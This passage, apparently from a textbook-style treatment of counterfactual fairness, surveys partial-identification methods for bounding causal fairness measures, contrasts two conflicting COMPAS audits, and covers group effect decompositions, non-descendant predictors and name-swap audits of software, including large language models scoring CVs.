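A researcher who doesn't want to pick a convention can report every answer that the data allow. On the invented test, the predictor X − 10A has an average counterfactual gap of 0 when ρ is 1 and 16.0 points when ρ is −1, and no other way of pairing the two groups' scores gives an average outside that range. Reporting the range is less satisfying than reporting "perfectly fair", but it requires no assumption about the pairing. Statisticians use the term partial identification for computing the range of values that a quantity can take across all models consistent with the data and the assumptions.

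The range covers only the models that the method considers. Most methods vary either the causal graph, the strength of hidden common causes or the equations, and fix the other two. A narrow range may therefore mean that the answer is nearly certain, or that the method fixed something the answer depends on.

### Many graphs, linear equations

Valério and colleagues vary the graph. Their audit has five steps.

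1. Resample the training records with replacement many times, and run the discovery algorithm BOSS on each resample, subject to any arrows that the user forbids or requires.
2. List every graph in each equivalence class that the algorithm returns.
3. Fit a causal model to each graph, and use it to generate one counterfactual record for each test person.
4. Run the classifier on these records. For each model, calculate the share of rejected people who would have been accepted, and the share of accepted people who would have been rejected.
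5. Report the average of these shares and the middle 95% of them across the models.

Resampling accounts for the limited number of records, and listing the whole class accounts for arrows whose direction the data cannot determine.

They first tried this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers saw the features but not A. The table gives the share of rejected people with A = 0 who would have been accepted if A had been 1, for a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees.

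| What the user tells the algorithm | Average share that flips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |

The wide interval in the top row mixes two kinds of graph. The 100 resamples produced 327 graphs with no knowledge supplied and 109, exactly a third, when the user put A first. This matches the example of religion, district and school, where religion comes first in one graph out of three. In most of the graphs where A does not come first, A affects nothing, so no decision flips. The average of 0.210 is close to a third of 0.595 and is not typical of either kind of graph.

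Forbidding the arrow from A to X₁ leads to a confident finding of no discrimination from the same records. The interval shows how much the results vary across the permitted graphs, so a user who forbids the wrong arrow will get a narrow interval around a wrong answer.

For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues used data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending within two years from age, sex, criminal record and the severity of the charge, but not race. In the causal graphs, they required race, age and sex to come before all other variables and allowed no links among those three. They fitted linear equations to each graph. A positive prediction means reoffending, so a flip to positive harms the defendant.

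| Classifier | White defendants cleared by the classifier who would be flagged if Black | Black defendants flagged by the classifier who would be cleared if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

These intervals are very narrow because, under the linear formula for counterfactual samples, the arrows among the other features have almost no effect on the counterfactual record. The remaining variation comes from differences between resamples and from the algorithm occasionally dropping an arrow from race.

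The paper's measure of graph uncertainty fits this explanation. It is 0 when every arrow appears in all of the graphs or none of them, and 1 when every arrow appears in half of them. For race and its descendants, adding the background knowledge raised the measure from 0.259 to 0.329, but the extra variation among the graphs made no difference to the answer, and the intervals for the flips shrank.

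Another probable reason the interval for gradient boosting has zero width is that decision trees split counts such as prior convictions between whole numbers. Two causal models that change a record by 1.7 and by 1.8 convictions therefore usually lead to the same prediction. Logistic regression responds to any change, and it has the widest intervals in the table.

On the Adult data, the same kind of background knowledge turned an uncertain result into a confident finding of unfairness to women. In both datasets, the intervals leave out uncertainty about how individuals are paired, because a linear additive equation always keeps a person's remainder the same in the counterfactual. On the invented test, this audit would give a counterfactual score of 75, plus or minus sampling error.

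### Hidden common causes of a chosen strength

Valério and colleagues assume that no two variables share a hidden common cause. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) instead fix the graph and vary the strength of a hidden common cause. Their equations are additive but can be nonlinear. In their graph for the law school data, race affects earlier grades and the admission test score, and grades also affect the test score.

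1. Fit the equations on the assumption that the error terms for grades and test scores are independent. Train a predictor on those errors, which makes it counterfactually fair if the assumption is true.
2. Choose a correlation p between the two errors, to stand for a hidden common cause, and fit the equations again with p held at that value.
3. Generate each student's counterfactual record from the refitted model.
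4. Feed those records to the original predictor and average the squared change in its output.
5. Repeat for other values of p.

Once the researcher fixes p, which the data cannot determine, the data determine everything else. Russell and colleagues had trained against a short list of models, whereas this procedure covers a continuous family. A researcher can also work backwards by deciding how much unfairness would be unacceptable, finding the smallest p that produces it, and asking experts whether so strong a hidden cause is plausible. Epidemiologists have argued this way since the debate over smoking and lung cancer.

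The worst case is harder to find with more than two features, because the correlations constrain one another. If one error has correlation p with each of two others, and those two are uncorrelated, then p cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore cap the size of each correlation and use gradient methods to search for the most damaging combination within that cap. They applied this method to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute.

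In the published curves for both datasets, unfairness jumped as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed nearly level over a long middle range, and rose again at the end. The researchers suspect that a slightly misspecified model caused the jump and numerical instability caused the final rise.

The long level stretch is less surprising than it looks. The hidden cause in this method affects two features, but never the protected attribute, and in linear equations such a cause has no effect on the counterfactual record. The invented test with study hours shows this. At p = 0.6, the model that fits the data has no effect of studying on scores at all:

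H = 6 + 2A + 2V and X = 50 + 10A + 10W,

where V and W now have correlation 0.6. The person who scored 65 and studied 7 hours has V = 0.5 and W = 1.5, and would have studied 9 hours and scored 75 with A = 1, exactly as before. Any unfairness that the method detects must therefore come from the curved terms in the equations, or from the penalty that keeps their coefficients small. The hidden cause would matter for a narrower definition of fairness that accepts study hours as a legitimate influence. With the hours kept at 7, this model gives a score of 75, where the model with independent errors gave 69.

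Kilbertus and colleagues also report that two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without, are more unfair than their fair predictor at any p. That comparison is weak because they score the ordinary predictors by how far their outputs differ from the fair predictor's on the real records, which is not a counterfactual gap. A perfectly fair predictor that used other information would also score badly.

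The more damaging kind of hidden cause affects the protected attribute itself, like the region that determined both religion and schooling. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for it. They do not bound the gap for one person's full record. They bound three group-level effects that together make up the observed difference between groups:

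- the direct effect, which A has on the outcome without going through any other feature;
- the indirect effect, which A has through features that it influences;
- the spurious effect, the difference that would remain between the two groups of people even if everybody's A were set to the same value, because the groups differ in other ways.

A number Γ ≥ 1 limits how strong the hidden causes can be. For two groups, Γ = 2 means that learning a person's hidden traits can at most double or halve the odds that the person belongs to a given group. If Γ = 1, there are no hidden common causes.

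On the invented test, 16% of the people with A = 1 score above 70. If Γ is 1, 16% of the people with A = 0 would also have scored above 70 had they had A = 1. If Γ is 2, that share is between half and twice 16%, or from 8% to 32%. Schröder and colleagues rewrite each of the three effects as a combination of quantities that the data determine and counterfactual quantities like this share, which the data do not determine. They set the counterfactual quantities to the highest or lowest values that Γ allows, and prove that no tighter range is possible under the same assumptions.

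They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst end of each range close to zero. Here the outcome is the network's own output, whose formula is known, so they need to limit only the hidden causes that link A to the features. The table shows the ranges on simulated data with a hidden common cause of A and the outcome, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
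|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Constraint that ignores hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

The improvement over the simpler constraint is modest. That model's direct effect varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about as large as the effect itself. The score also consists of the same ranges that training minimises, although in a separate simulation the ranges contained the true effects when Γ was large enough.

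Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of US inmates. The unconstrained network tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the constrained one predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody can say whether the Γ in such a study is large enough, because it limits the influence of causes that nobody measured. In the invented country where every northern family has the same religion, region determines religion completely, so no finite Γ would be large enough.

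### A second model trained to disagree

Even with a known graph and no hidden common causes, different equations fit the same data. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a practical way to find out how much the counterfactuals from these equations can differ.

First they train a deep generative model with whatever assumptions the researcher is willing to build into the network. Then they train a second network of the same design to fit the data as well as the first while giving counterfactuals as different from the first network's as possible. If the two networks still agree, the assumptions determine the answer. If they disagree, the size of the disagreement is an estimate of how wrong the first model could be. Training became unstable with a loss function that simply rewarded disagreement, because disagreement can grow without limit. They therefore set a target level of disagreement, train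 the network to reach it, and repeat with higher targets until the fit deteriorates.

They tested this on two simulated systems. One used the handwritten digits of Pawlowski and colleagues, where brightness depends on stroke thickness and a single background variable, and always increases with that variable. The fit began to worsen as soon as they required any disagreement, as the theorem about preserving ranks predicts.

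The other system had two background variables and a two-dimensional outcome generated by a randomly initialised neural network. The only assumption was that the equation was invertible. This time the fit stayed good until the disagreement reached about 1, on a scale where 1 is roughly the average squared difference that changing the cause makes to an outcome. The counterfactuals could therefore be wrong by about as much as the intervention changes the outcome, which makes them close to useless for judging an individual case.

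On the invented test, a pair of flexible networks could end up as the shift model and the mirror model. The root-mean-square difference between their counterfactual scores is 20 points, twice the difference between the groups.

The search covers only models the network can represent. In the digit example, the network's design forces brightness to rise with the background variable at every thickness, so the search cannot find a model that reverses direction for thick strokes. The test shows that this assumption determines the answer, but not that the assumption is true. The search can also fail because training got stuck. A large disagreement between two equally good fits is therefore solid evidence that the answer is ambiguous, but a small disagreement is weaker evidence that it is not.

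### Every model on a given graph

When all features take only a few values, a researcher can cover every possible equation without searching. The idea goes back to work by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl in the 1990s. However complicated a background variable is, it affects the outcome only by determining which rule turns a person's causes into an outcome, and there are finitely many such rules.

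Reduce the invented test to whether a person scores above 70, which 2% of the group with A = 0 and 16% of the group with A = 1 do. There are four types of people: those who would pass in either group, those who would pass in neither, those who would pass only with A = 1, and those who would pass only with A = 0. Call their shares a, n, h and r. If A shares no hidden common cause with the score, the shares are the same in both groups, and the data require

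a + r = 0.02, a + h = 0.16, a + n + h + r = 1.

The shares cannot be negative, so a can be anything from 0 to 0.02. Among rejected people with A = 0, the share who would have passed with A = 1 is h/(n + h) = (0.16 − a)/0.98, which lies between 14.3% and 16.3%. This range is narrow enough to be useful, and it requires no assumption about pairing. Among admitted people with A = 0, the share who would also have passed with A = 1 is a/0.02, which can be anything from 0% to 100%.

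More detailed records make such ranges wider. People who scored between 60 and 70 make up about 14% of the group with A = 0. Since 16% of the whole group would pass with A = 1, those who would pass could include everyone in this slice or no one. The range is 0% to 100% for any slice that makes up less than 16% of the group, as long as the rest of the group is large enough to contain all the passes. Counterfactual fairness conditions on a person's entire record, so the slices are as small as possible.

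Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, turn this into a general method. They list the types for each variable and write the observed distribution and the fairness measure as sums of the types' shares. They then find the smallest and largest values of the measure by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. These bounds are the tightest possible because the types cover every model on the graph. The same method works for the total effect, effects along chosen paths, and effects for people with a given record. The computation grows quickly, since a yes-or-no feature with four yes-or-no causes has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 types, although only the variables that cause the ambiguity need a full list.

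Three of the four researchers had published a simpler method shortly before, in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019). They prove that, on a known graph without hidden common causes, the counterfactual prediction is unidentifiable exactly when the person's profile includes a feature that A affects and that affects the prediction. Since the value that feature would have had is unknown, they use the value that gives the highest prediction for the upper limit and the one that gives the lowest for the lower limit. This method ignores how common each value is in the other group, and for the rejected people with A = 0 it gives a range of 0% to 100%, compared with 14.3% to 16.3% using the types.

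Wu and colleagues compared the two on simulated data with four yes-or-no variables and no hidden common causes. The table shows the effect of changing A on the chance of a positive decision for each of four profiles.

| Profile | True effect | Simpler limits | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 |
| 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 |
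| 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 |

They count an effect within 0.1 of zero as fair. By that threshold, the linear programme finds fairness for profile 2 and discrimination for profile 3, while the simpler limits leave both undecided. On the Adult data, with eight profiles built from age, education and marital status, the programme finds discrimination in four and fairness in one, and leaves three undecided. The simpler limits give a result for one profile fewer.

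When the graph has a hidden common cause of every variable, the ranges give no information about the counterfactual decision. Wu and colleagues report that the true effects fall inside their ranges for all four profiles, and offer this as a validation of the method. But the first range runs from −0.4548 to 0.5452, and the other three are also exactly 1 wide. The chance of a positive decision is known in the actual world and can be anything from 0 to 1 in the counterfactual world, so a range covering every possible difference must contain the true effect. If a hidden common cause of group and features is unrestricted, one group's records provide no information about the other, which is why Schröder and colleagues need a limit on its strength.

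Ranges can also help build a predictor. Wu, Zhang and Wu adjust an existing classifier's decisions so that the upper limit on the effect of A is at most 0.05 for every profile, while changing accuracy as little as possible. On simulated data, where they could calculate the true effects, the effect stayed within 0.05 for all four profiles. With Kusner and colleagues' method that assumes additive noise, it did not. When that method used logistic regression, changing A moved the chance of a positive decision in one profile from 0 to 1. This version's accuracy was 59.7%, against 62.5% for the adjusted classifier and 56.6% for a predictor that used only non-descendants of A. On Adult, the adjusted classifier reached 69.5%, the predictor limited to non-descendants 66.9%, and ordinary logistic regression 77.2%.

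All of these ranges assume a single known graph. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, extend the simpler limits to an equivalence class without listing its graphs. They show that the limits depend on which features descend from A. Their algorithm runs a few independence tests on each feature, using only the variables directly linked to A, and sorts the features into definite descendants, definite non-descendants and possible descendants. It then computes the limits for every subset of the possible descendants in a person's profile and keeps the extremes. In the example of religion, district and school, both district and school are possible descendants of religion. Profiles with many possible descendants still take a lot of computation, because each one doubles the number of subsets.

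### Sampling the models

Linear programming finds the ends of a range. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, instead randomly sample many models that fit the data and look at the spread of the results. Their method also starts a step earlier, with the causal graph.

1. Run the discovery algorithm FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, to get a class of candidate graphs.
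2. Discard the graphs that contradict background knowledge.
3. For each remaining graph, replace every hidden variable with one that has a fixed number of states. Four connected yes-or-no variables need 17, one for each of their 16 combinations and one for the fairness measure. The researchers prove that this number is enough to represent any model on the graph.
4. Start with random equations and an even distribution over the hidden states.
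5. Assign each record a hidden state that could have produced it, adjust the equations to match, count how often each state occurs, and draw a new distribution based on the counts.
6. Repeat step 5 thousands of times, discard the early rounds, and calculate the fairness measure in each of the others. The middle 95% of the values is the reported interval.

On 50,000 simulated records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

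The prior, the weight that each model had before anyone saw the data, always affects a Bayesian interval for an unidentifiable quantity, however much data there are. Normally, more data shrink the interval towards the truth and the prior stops mattering. But every value of ρ gives the invented test scores the same probability, so after a million records the distribution of ρ is still exactly the prior. With a prior that spreads ρ evenly from −1 to 1, the 95% interval for the average gap of X − 10A is 2.5 to 15.8 points. If the prior spreads ρ evenly from 0 to 1, the interval is 1.8 to 11.1. Both intervals exclude zero, the gap under the shift model, although no observation counts against that model.

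Rho and colleagues describe their interval as containing the answers of 95% of the models that fit the data. But infinitely many models fit, so the 95% depends on how the prior weights them. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case. This is closer to a true range, but models with little prior weight are rarely sampled, so a few thousand draws can miss the ends of the range.

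### Two audits of COMPAS

Rho and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS score itself, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. They reduced every variable to two values: Black or not, over 30 or not, male or female, felony or misdemeanour, and more than two prior convictions or not. Where FCI left a link undetermined, they allowed a hidden common cause if one was possible. They ended up with one graph for each protected attribute, so their COMPAS intervals do not cover uncertainty about the graph.

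In the graph for race, race is linked to the other variables only through hidden common causes, so no path of arrows leads from it to the score. The direct effect, the indirect effect and the counterfactual effect for any individual are therefore zero, and Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS meets Kusner's definition of counterfactual fairness for race. The spurious effect is between 0.235 and 0.277.

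That interval is narrow because, if race affects nothing, the spurious effect equals the difference between the groups' rates of high scores, which is 0.254 in the data. Its width comes only from the finite sample and the sampler's noise. Rho and colleagues describe the result as the increase in a non-Black defendant's chance of a high score had that person been Black. But under their graph, that person's score would not have changed, and the spurious effect compares two different groups of people. Rho and colleagues argue that this effect should still count as unfair, since software might infer something like a postcode and use it against Black defendants.

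The graph has no direct arrow from sex to the score, but sex can affect the charge and the number of convictions. The table shows how a woman's chance of a high score would change if she had been a man.

| Woman's record | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|
| At most two priors, misdemeanour | 0.079 to 0.474 |
| At most two priors, felony | −0.063 to 0.310 |
| More than two priors, misdemeanour | −0.356 to 0.066 |
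| More than two priors, felony | −0.408 to −0.020 |

The sign is undetermined in two of the four groups. In the other two, it probably depends heavily on the coding. A woman with few convictions and a misdemeanour is at the bottom of both scales, so being a man could only have given her a worse record. A woman with many convictions and a felony is at the top of both, so being a man could only have given her a better one. Finer categories might well give a different pattern.

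The age results are hard to interpret. For defendants over 30, being under 30 would directly raise the chance of a high score by 0.033 to 0.451. For defendants under 30, being over 30 would directly change that chance by −0.235 to 0.001. Both results suggest that COMPAS favours older people, though the second interval just includes zero. But for people under 30 with more than two convictions, the full effect of being over 30 is an increase of 0.029 to 0.367 for those charged with a misdemeanour and 0.012 to 0.254 for those charged with a felony. Rho and colleagues note that the results need not contradict each other. The increase cannot come from having had more years to collect convictions, because these people are already in the top category. For people with fewer convictions, the sampler did not converge.

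The findings on race look irreconcilable with those of Valério and colleagues. In one audit, race makes no difference to any individual. In the other, changing it would flip between a quarter and two-fifths of predictions. Both audits report almost no uncertainty. The table lists four differences between the audits, followed by their results.

| | Valério and colleagues | Rho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
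| Audited predictor | Classifiers that they trained themselves, without race as an input | The COMPAS score, high or not |
| How race relates to the criminal record | Race may affect it, with no hidden common causes | Only through hidden common causes |
| Equations | Linear | Any, on two-valued variables |
| Comparison | Black and white defendants | Black defendants and everyone else |
| Individual effect of race | 26.5% to 42.2% of white defendants cleared by the classifier would be flagged | Zero |

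The choice of causal graph matters most. Black defendants in Broward County have longer records on average. Valério and colleagues treat the part of that difference not explained by age and sex as an effect of race, so a white defendant's counterfactual record is longer, often by enough to move the prediction across the classifier's threshold. Rho and colleagues attribute that part to hidden common causes, so the counterfactual record is the same as the real one. These assumptions correspond to the two extremes in the invented example about religion and northern schools, and the data fit both. Applying both graphs to the same predictor would not resolve the conflict. Under Rho and colleagues' graph, none of Valério and colleagues' classifiers would change any predictions, because the classifiers do not use race and the graph leaves every other feature unchanged.

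Both audits report narrow intervals because each fixed in advance how much of the difference in records hidden common causes explain. An audit that let this share range from none to all would report that between 0% and about 27% of the white defendants cleared by the logistic regression would have been flagged if Black.

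## Fairness tests that avoid individual counterfactuals

A range of 0% to 27% is useful only if one of the values in it is correct. Some philosophers doubt that any value is correct when the question is what would have happened to a person if their race or sex had been different.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim that a college would not have rejected an applicant, Nora, had she not been Latina. Evaluating this claim requires deciding what to change about Nora and what to keep, which depends on what race is. If races are biological types, a researcher can imagine switching the type and keeping the rest of Nora. If races do not exist, there is nothing to switch. If races are social categories created by history and unequal power, they argue, nobody can change Nora's race separately from the social arrangements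 that give it meaning. Only the biological view suits the causal model, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated.

In 2020, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann similarly argued that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. A causal arrow from being a woman to being expected to look after children would then be a mistake, like an arrow from being a bachelor to being unmarried.

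I find the step from "socially created" to "impossible to vary" weak, because money is socially created too, and we can sensibly ask what someone would have done with more of it. Vagueness is a more serious problem. Nora might have had another surname on her form, or adoptive parents, or ancestors from another continent. Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that researchers have no neutral way to rank these alternatives by their similarity to the real Nora.

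Kusner and colleagues had replied to such doubts that experimenters can at least change the race an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreement on what a perception of race is either. That answer goes too far for software. A researcher can replace one name with another in a file and observe the program's response without settling what race is. The researcher needs a theory of race to interpret that response as a response to race.

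The correlation ρ between a person's two potential scores is unidentified, meaning that every value describes a definite way the world could be, but the data can't determine which is right. What Nora would have been like without being Latina, by contrast, is undefined until someone specifies what would change. Partial identification can't fix this, because a range that covers several meanings of the question mixes answers to different questions. Even after the change is specified, the answer may still be unidentified.

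The tests below need less than a counterfactual version of a person. Each answers a narrower question.

### Effects on groups

Plečko and Bareinboim propose a simplified causal graph, the standard fairness model, which sorts the measured variables into four sets: the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, features Z that A does not affect (such as age), and features W that A may affect (such as education). A and Z may share hidden common causes, but no other two sets may. Arrows within Z or within W can point either way, and Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the direction of these arrows does not change the group effects. This removes much of the ambiguity that discovery algorithms leave.

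In this model, data determine the following average for any choice of groups i, j and k:

m(i, j, k) = Σ E[Y | A = i, Z = z, W = w] · P(w | A = j, Z = z) · P(z | A = k),

where the sum runs over all values of z and w. It is the average outcome if decision-makers treated people as members of group i, the features in W arose as they do in group j, and the features in Z had the distribution they have in group k. Changing one position at a time splits the gap between the groups into three parts:

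- direct effect: m(1, 0, 0) − m(0, 0, 0)
- indirect effect: m(1, 1, 0) − m(1, 0, 0)
- spurious effect: m(1, 1, 1) − m(1, 1, 0)

The middle terms cancel, so the three parts add up to the difference between the groups' average outcomes. The formulas combine averages over different people, so they don't depend on ρ.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 are the classic example. In the six largest departments combined, men were about 14 percentage points more likely to get in than women. The table uses these departments' counts, which statistics textbooks often reprint.

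| Department | Share of men who applied there | Share of women who applied there | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |

Here W is the department and Z is empty, so there is no spurious effect. If the departments had admitted women at the men's rates, and women had applied to the same departments, 30.2% of women would have been admitted instead of 30.4%. The direct effect of being male is therefore about −0.1 points, and nearly the whole gap comes from women applying to departments that rejected most applicants.

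The order of the steps matters, however. Changing the departments first and the treatment second gives a direct effect of −7.1 points and an indirect effect of 21.3. This order gives more weight to department A, where women did much better than men but few women applied. Plečko and Bareinboim average the two orders, which gives −3.6 and 17.8.

They also analyse the salaries of US government employees in 2018 census data, where men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. Z contains age, race and nationality, and W contains family status, education and job information. In the February 2023 version of the report, the direct effect is $9,980 (±1,049), the indirect effect $5,126 (±778) and the spurious effect −$1,675 (±955).

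These figures do not add up as printed. Plečko and Bareinboim define the spurious effect in the opposite direction, from men to women, and subtract it, so the total is 9,980 + 5,126 + 1,675 = $16,781. If the printed sign is wrong, the total is $13,431, which is close to $14,000, so a sign error is likely. The direct effect is the largest part either way. It covers every influence of sex that does not pass through the listed features, so an unrecorded difference between men's and women's jobs would count as direct discrimination.

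The group effects can detect a direct effect that counterfactual fairness misses. Under its original salary model, the invented company passes the test of counterfactual fairness only because two effects cancel. Men get one unit more than women for the same performance (a direct effect of +1), but women perform one unit better (an indirect effect of −1). A court would probably want to know about the direct effect.

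Averages can also hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by the same amount among older ones. The average direct effect among female applicants is only 3.6 points. Computing the effect separately by age reveals the pattern. The data still determine these age-specific effects because A does not affect age in the model.

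A hidden common cause of W and Y would also invalidate the split between direct and indirect effects. In the test with study hours, the direct effect of group membership on scores is four points if studying raises scores, and ten if a hidden cause explains the whole link between studying and scores.

### Predictors restricted to non-descendants

A developer can sometimes avoid asking what a person would have been like with a different protected attribute by using only features that the attribute does not affect. A predictor built from these features is counterfactually fair for every ρ, even if there are hidden common causes. The developer only has to know which features qualify.

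*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* gives a method for finding non-descendants of A when the data don't determine the direction of every arrow. Like the later algorithm by Su and colleagues, it separates definite non-descendants from definite and possible descendants. The Fair predictor uses only the definite non-descendants. FairRelax also uses the possible descendants, at some risk of unfairness.

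If A has no causes among the measured variables, the "possible" category is empty. In the example of religion, district and school, if nothing in the model causes religion, the line between religion and district must point to district. The line between district and school must then point to school, because two arrows meeting at district would contradict the data. The researchers prove that the category is empty in general under this condition, so the developer can pick the right features without knowing the rest of the graph.

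On simulated data from 100 random graphs with ten variables each, the typical error (RMSE) was 0.62 for a predictor that used all the variables, 1.03 for FairRelax and 1.14 for Fair. On 100 graphs with 40 variables each, the errors were 0.60, 0.76 and 0.80. The extra error of FairRelax and Fair is smaller in larger graphs because A affects a smaller share of the variables.

On real data from 395 students, predicting maths grades fairly with respect to sex barely increased the error, from 3.49 to 3.51. The algorithm found that sex affected four features, namely study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. It treated all the others as non-descendants of sex. With so few records, a search algorithm can easily miss a weak arrow in the causal graph, which makes an affected feature look safe to use. The reported unfairness of zero would not reveal the mistake, because the researchers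 generated the counterfactual records from the same graph.

Su and colleagues report larger losses on bigger datasets. Their own method keeps all the features and adjusts the decisions so that the worst-case limits on the effect of A stay small.

| Accuracy | Adult | COMPAS | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no fairness constraint | 78.7% | 68.3% | 78.4% |
| Definite non-descendants only | 70.4% | 63.1% | 71.9% |
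| All features, with worst-case limits | 75.3% | 65.2% | 74.8% |

About three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so unless Su and colleagues rebalanced the data, predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate than the predictor that used only non-descendants.

That predictor also had unfairness scores of 0.097 on Adult and 0.188 on COMPAS. True non-descendants would give zero, so some of the predictor's features must have depended on sex or race in the graph that generated the test records. Su and colleagues picked that graph at random from the equivalence class an algorithm had learned, so the scores can't show how fair the predictors really are.

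Decisions based only on non-descendants of a protected attribute can still differ greatly between groups, even if the list of non-descendants is perfect. In the invented country where region determines religion, a college that admits only northerners is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, yet it admits nobody of the southern religion. Plečko and Bareinboim criticise counterfactual fairness for ignoring such spurious effects, and give the example of redlining, the rejection of loan applicants by postcode. Kusner and colleagues would treat region as protected too, but that requires data on region.

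### Changing the input

Auditors of software can also leave the person's life alone and change what the software receives.

In an example from *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025), auditors suspect that a system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage penalises red cars. They edit the colour of the car in the video, which leaves its speed unchanged, so any change in the ticketing rate comes from the colour that the system perceives. Lending drivers cars of random colours would not isolate this effect, because other people may react to a red car in ways that change its speed.

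Swapping a name on a CV works the same way. In a 2003 field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to American employers and found that white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. They had to compare averages, because an employer who has read a CV can't read it afresh under another name. An auditor can run a program on both versions and observe both outputs, so neither outcome is missing for this narrow counterfactual.

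In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) audited five widely used models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with candidates' identities assigned at random. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar experience, education and skills, and lower scores to Black men. At a given hiring threshold, these differences changed the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures apply to that method and period rather than to current products.

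Random assignment makes the average differences trustworthy as effects of the edit. Interpreting them as effects of race also requires assuming that the edit changes nothing else the model responds to. A name may also suggest social class, age or an immigrant background, and using many names per group helps only if these other associations average out between the groups. As with the face classifier, an average can also hide equal changes in opposite directions, which are visible only in the pairs of outputs.

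The test also does not measure anything that happened before someone submitted the CV. A college that admits everyone who scores above 70 without reading names passes, even if group membership lowered some applicants' scores. A model can also infer race from a neighbourhood or school listed in the CV, which stays the same when the name changes. Editing those details too brings back the original problem, because somebody must decide which neighbourhood the person would have lived in.

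### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim call a counterfactual distribution realizable if an experimenter can physically draw samples from it. Their basic constraint is that a person or other unit can go through each mechanism only once. But an experimenter may be able to give different mechanisms different versions of the same cause. With the edited video, for example, the traffic reacts to the real colour and the ticketing system reacts to the edited one.

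They prove that, if an experimenter can control every arrow separately, the joint distribution is realizable exactly when none of the variables needed to produce the outcomes of interest has to occur under two different conditions. For example, suppose a college wants to know how a student's maths and reading scores would be related if the maths teacher thought the student belonged to one group and the reading teacher thought the student belonged to the other. An experiment could arrange this if each teacher forms a separate impression. If both teachers rely on one adviser's report, the adviser would have to write that report under two conditions, so the experiment is impossible.

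No experimenter can therefore sample the pair of scores X(0) and X(1), so ρ stays undetermined. Raghavan and Bareinboim present their work as answering the view that counterfactuals are untestable by nature. Their answer holds for some counterfactuals, but not for the score a person would have had in another group.

Their fairness example has two models that screen the same CVs, one for admission and one for a scholarship. The college wants an applicant from group 1 who gets in but receives no scholarship to be someone who would not have received one with A = 0 either. Let Y be admission and S the scholarship, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The measure is

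|P(Y(1) = 1, S(1) = 0) − P(Y(1) = 1, S(0) = 0)|.

The second term combines an admission decision under one group with a scholarship decision under the other, but ordinary experiments give both models the same name. In an invented example of what these experiments can miss, half the CVs mention a sport, and the models decide as follows.

| CV | Name suggests | Admitted | Scholarship |
|---|---|---|---|
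| Sport | Group 1 | Yes | No |
| Sport | Group 0 | No | Yes |
| No sport | Group 1 | No | Yes |
| No sport | Group 0 | Yes | No |

With names from either group, half the applicants get in, half win a scholarship and nobody gets both, and every statistic from the ordinary experiment is the same for the two groups. If the admission model is instead given a group 1 name and the scholarship model a group 0 name, the applicants who mention a sport get both. The first term of the measure is then 0.5 and the second is 0, and the difference of 0.5 shows that the decisions depend on the name.

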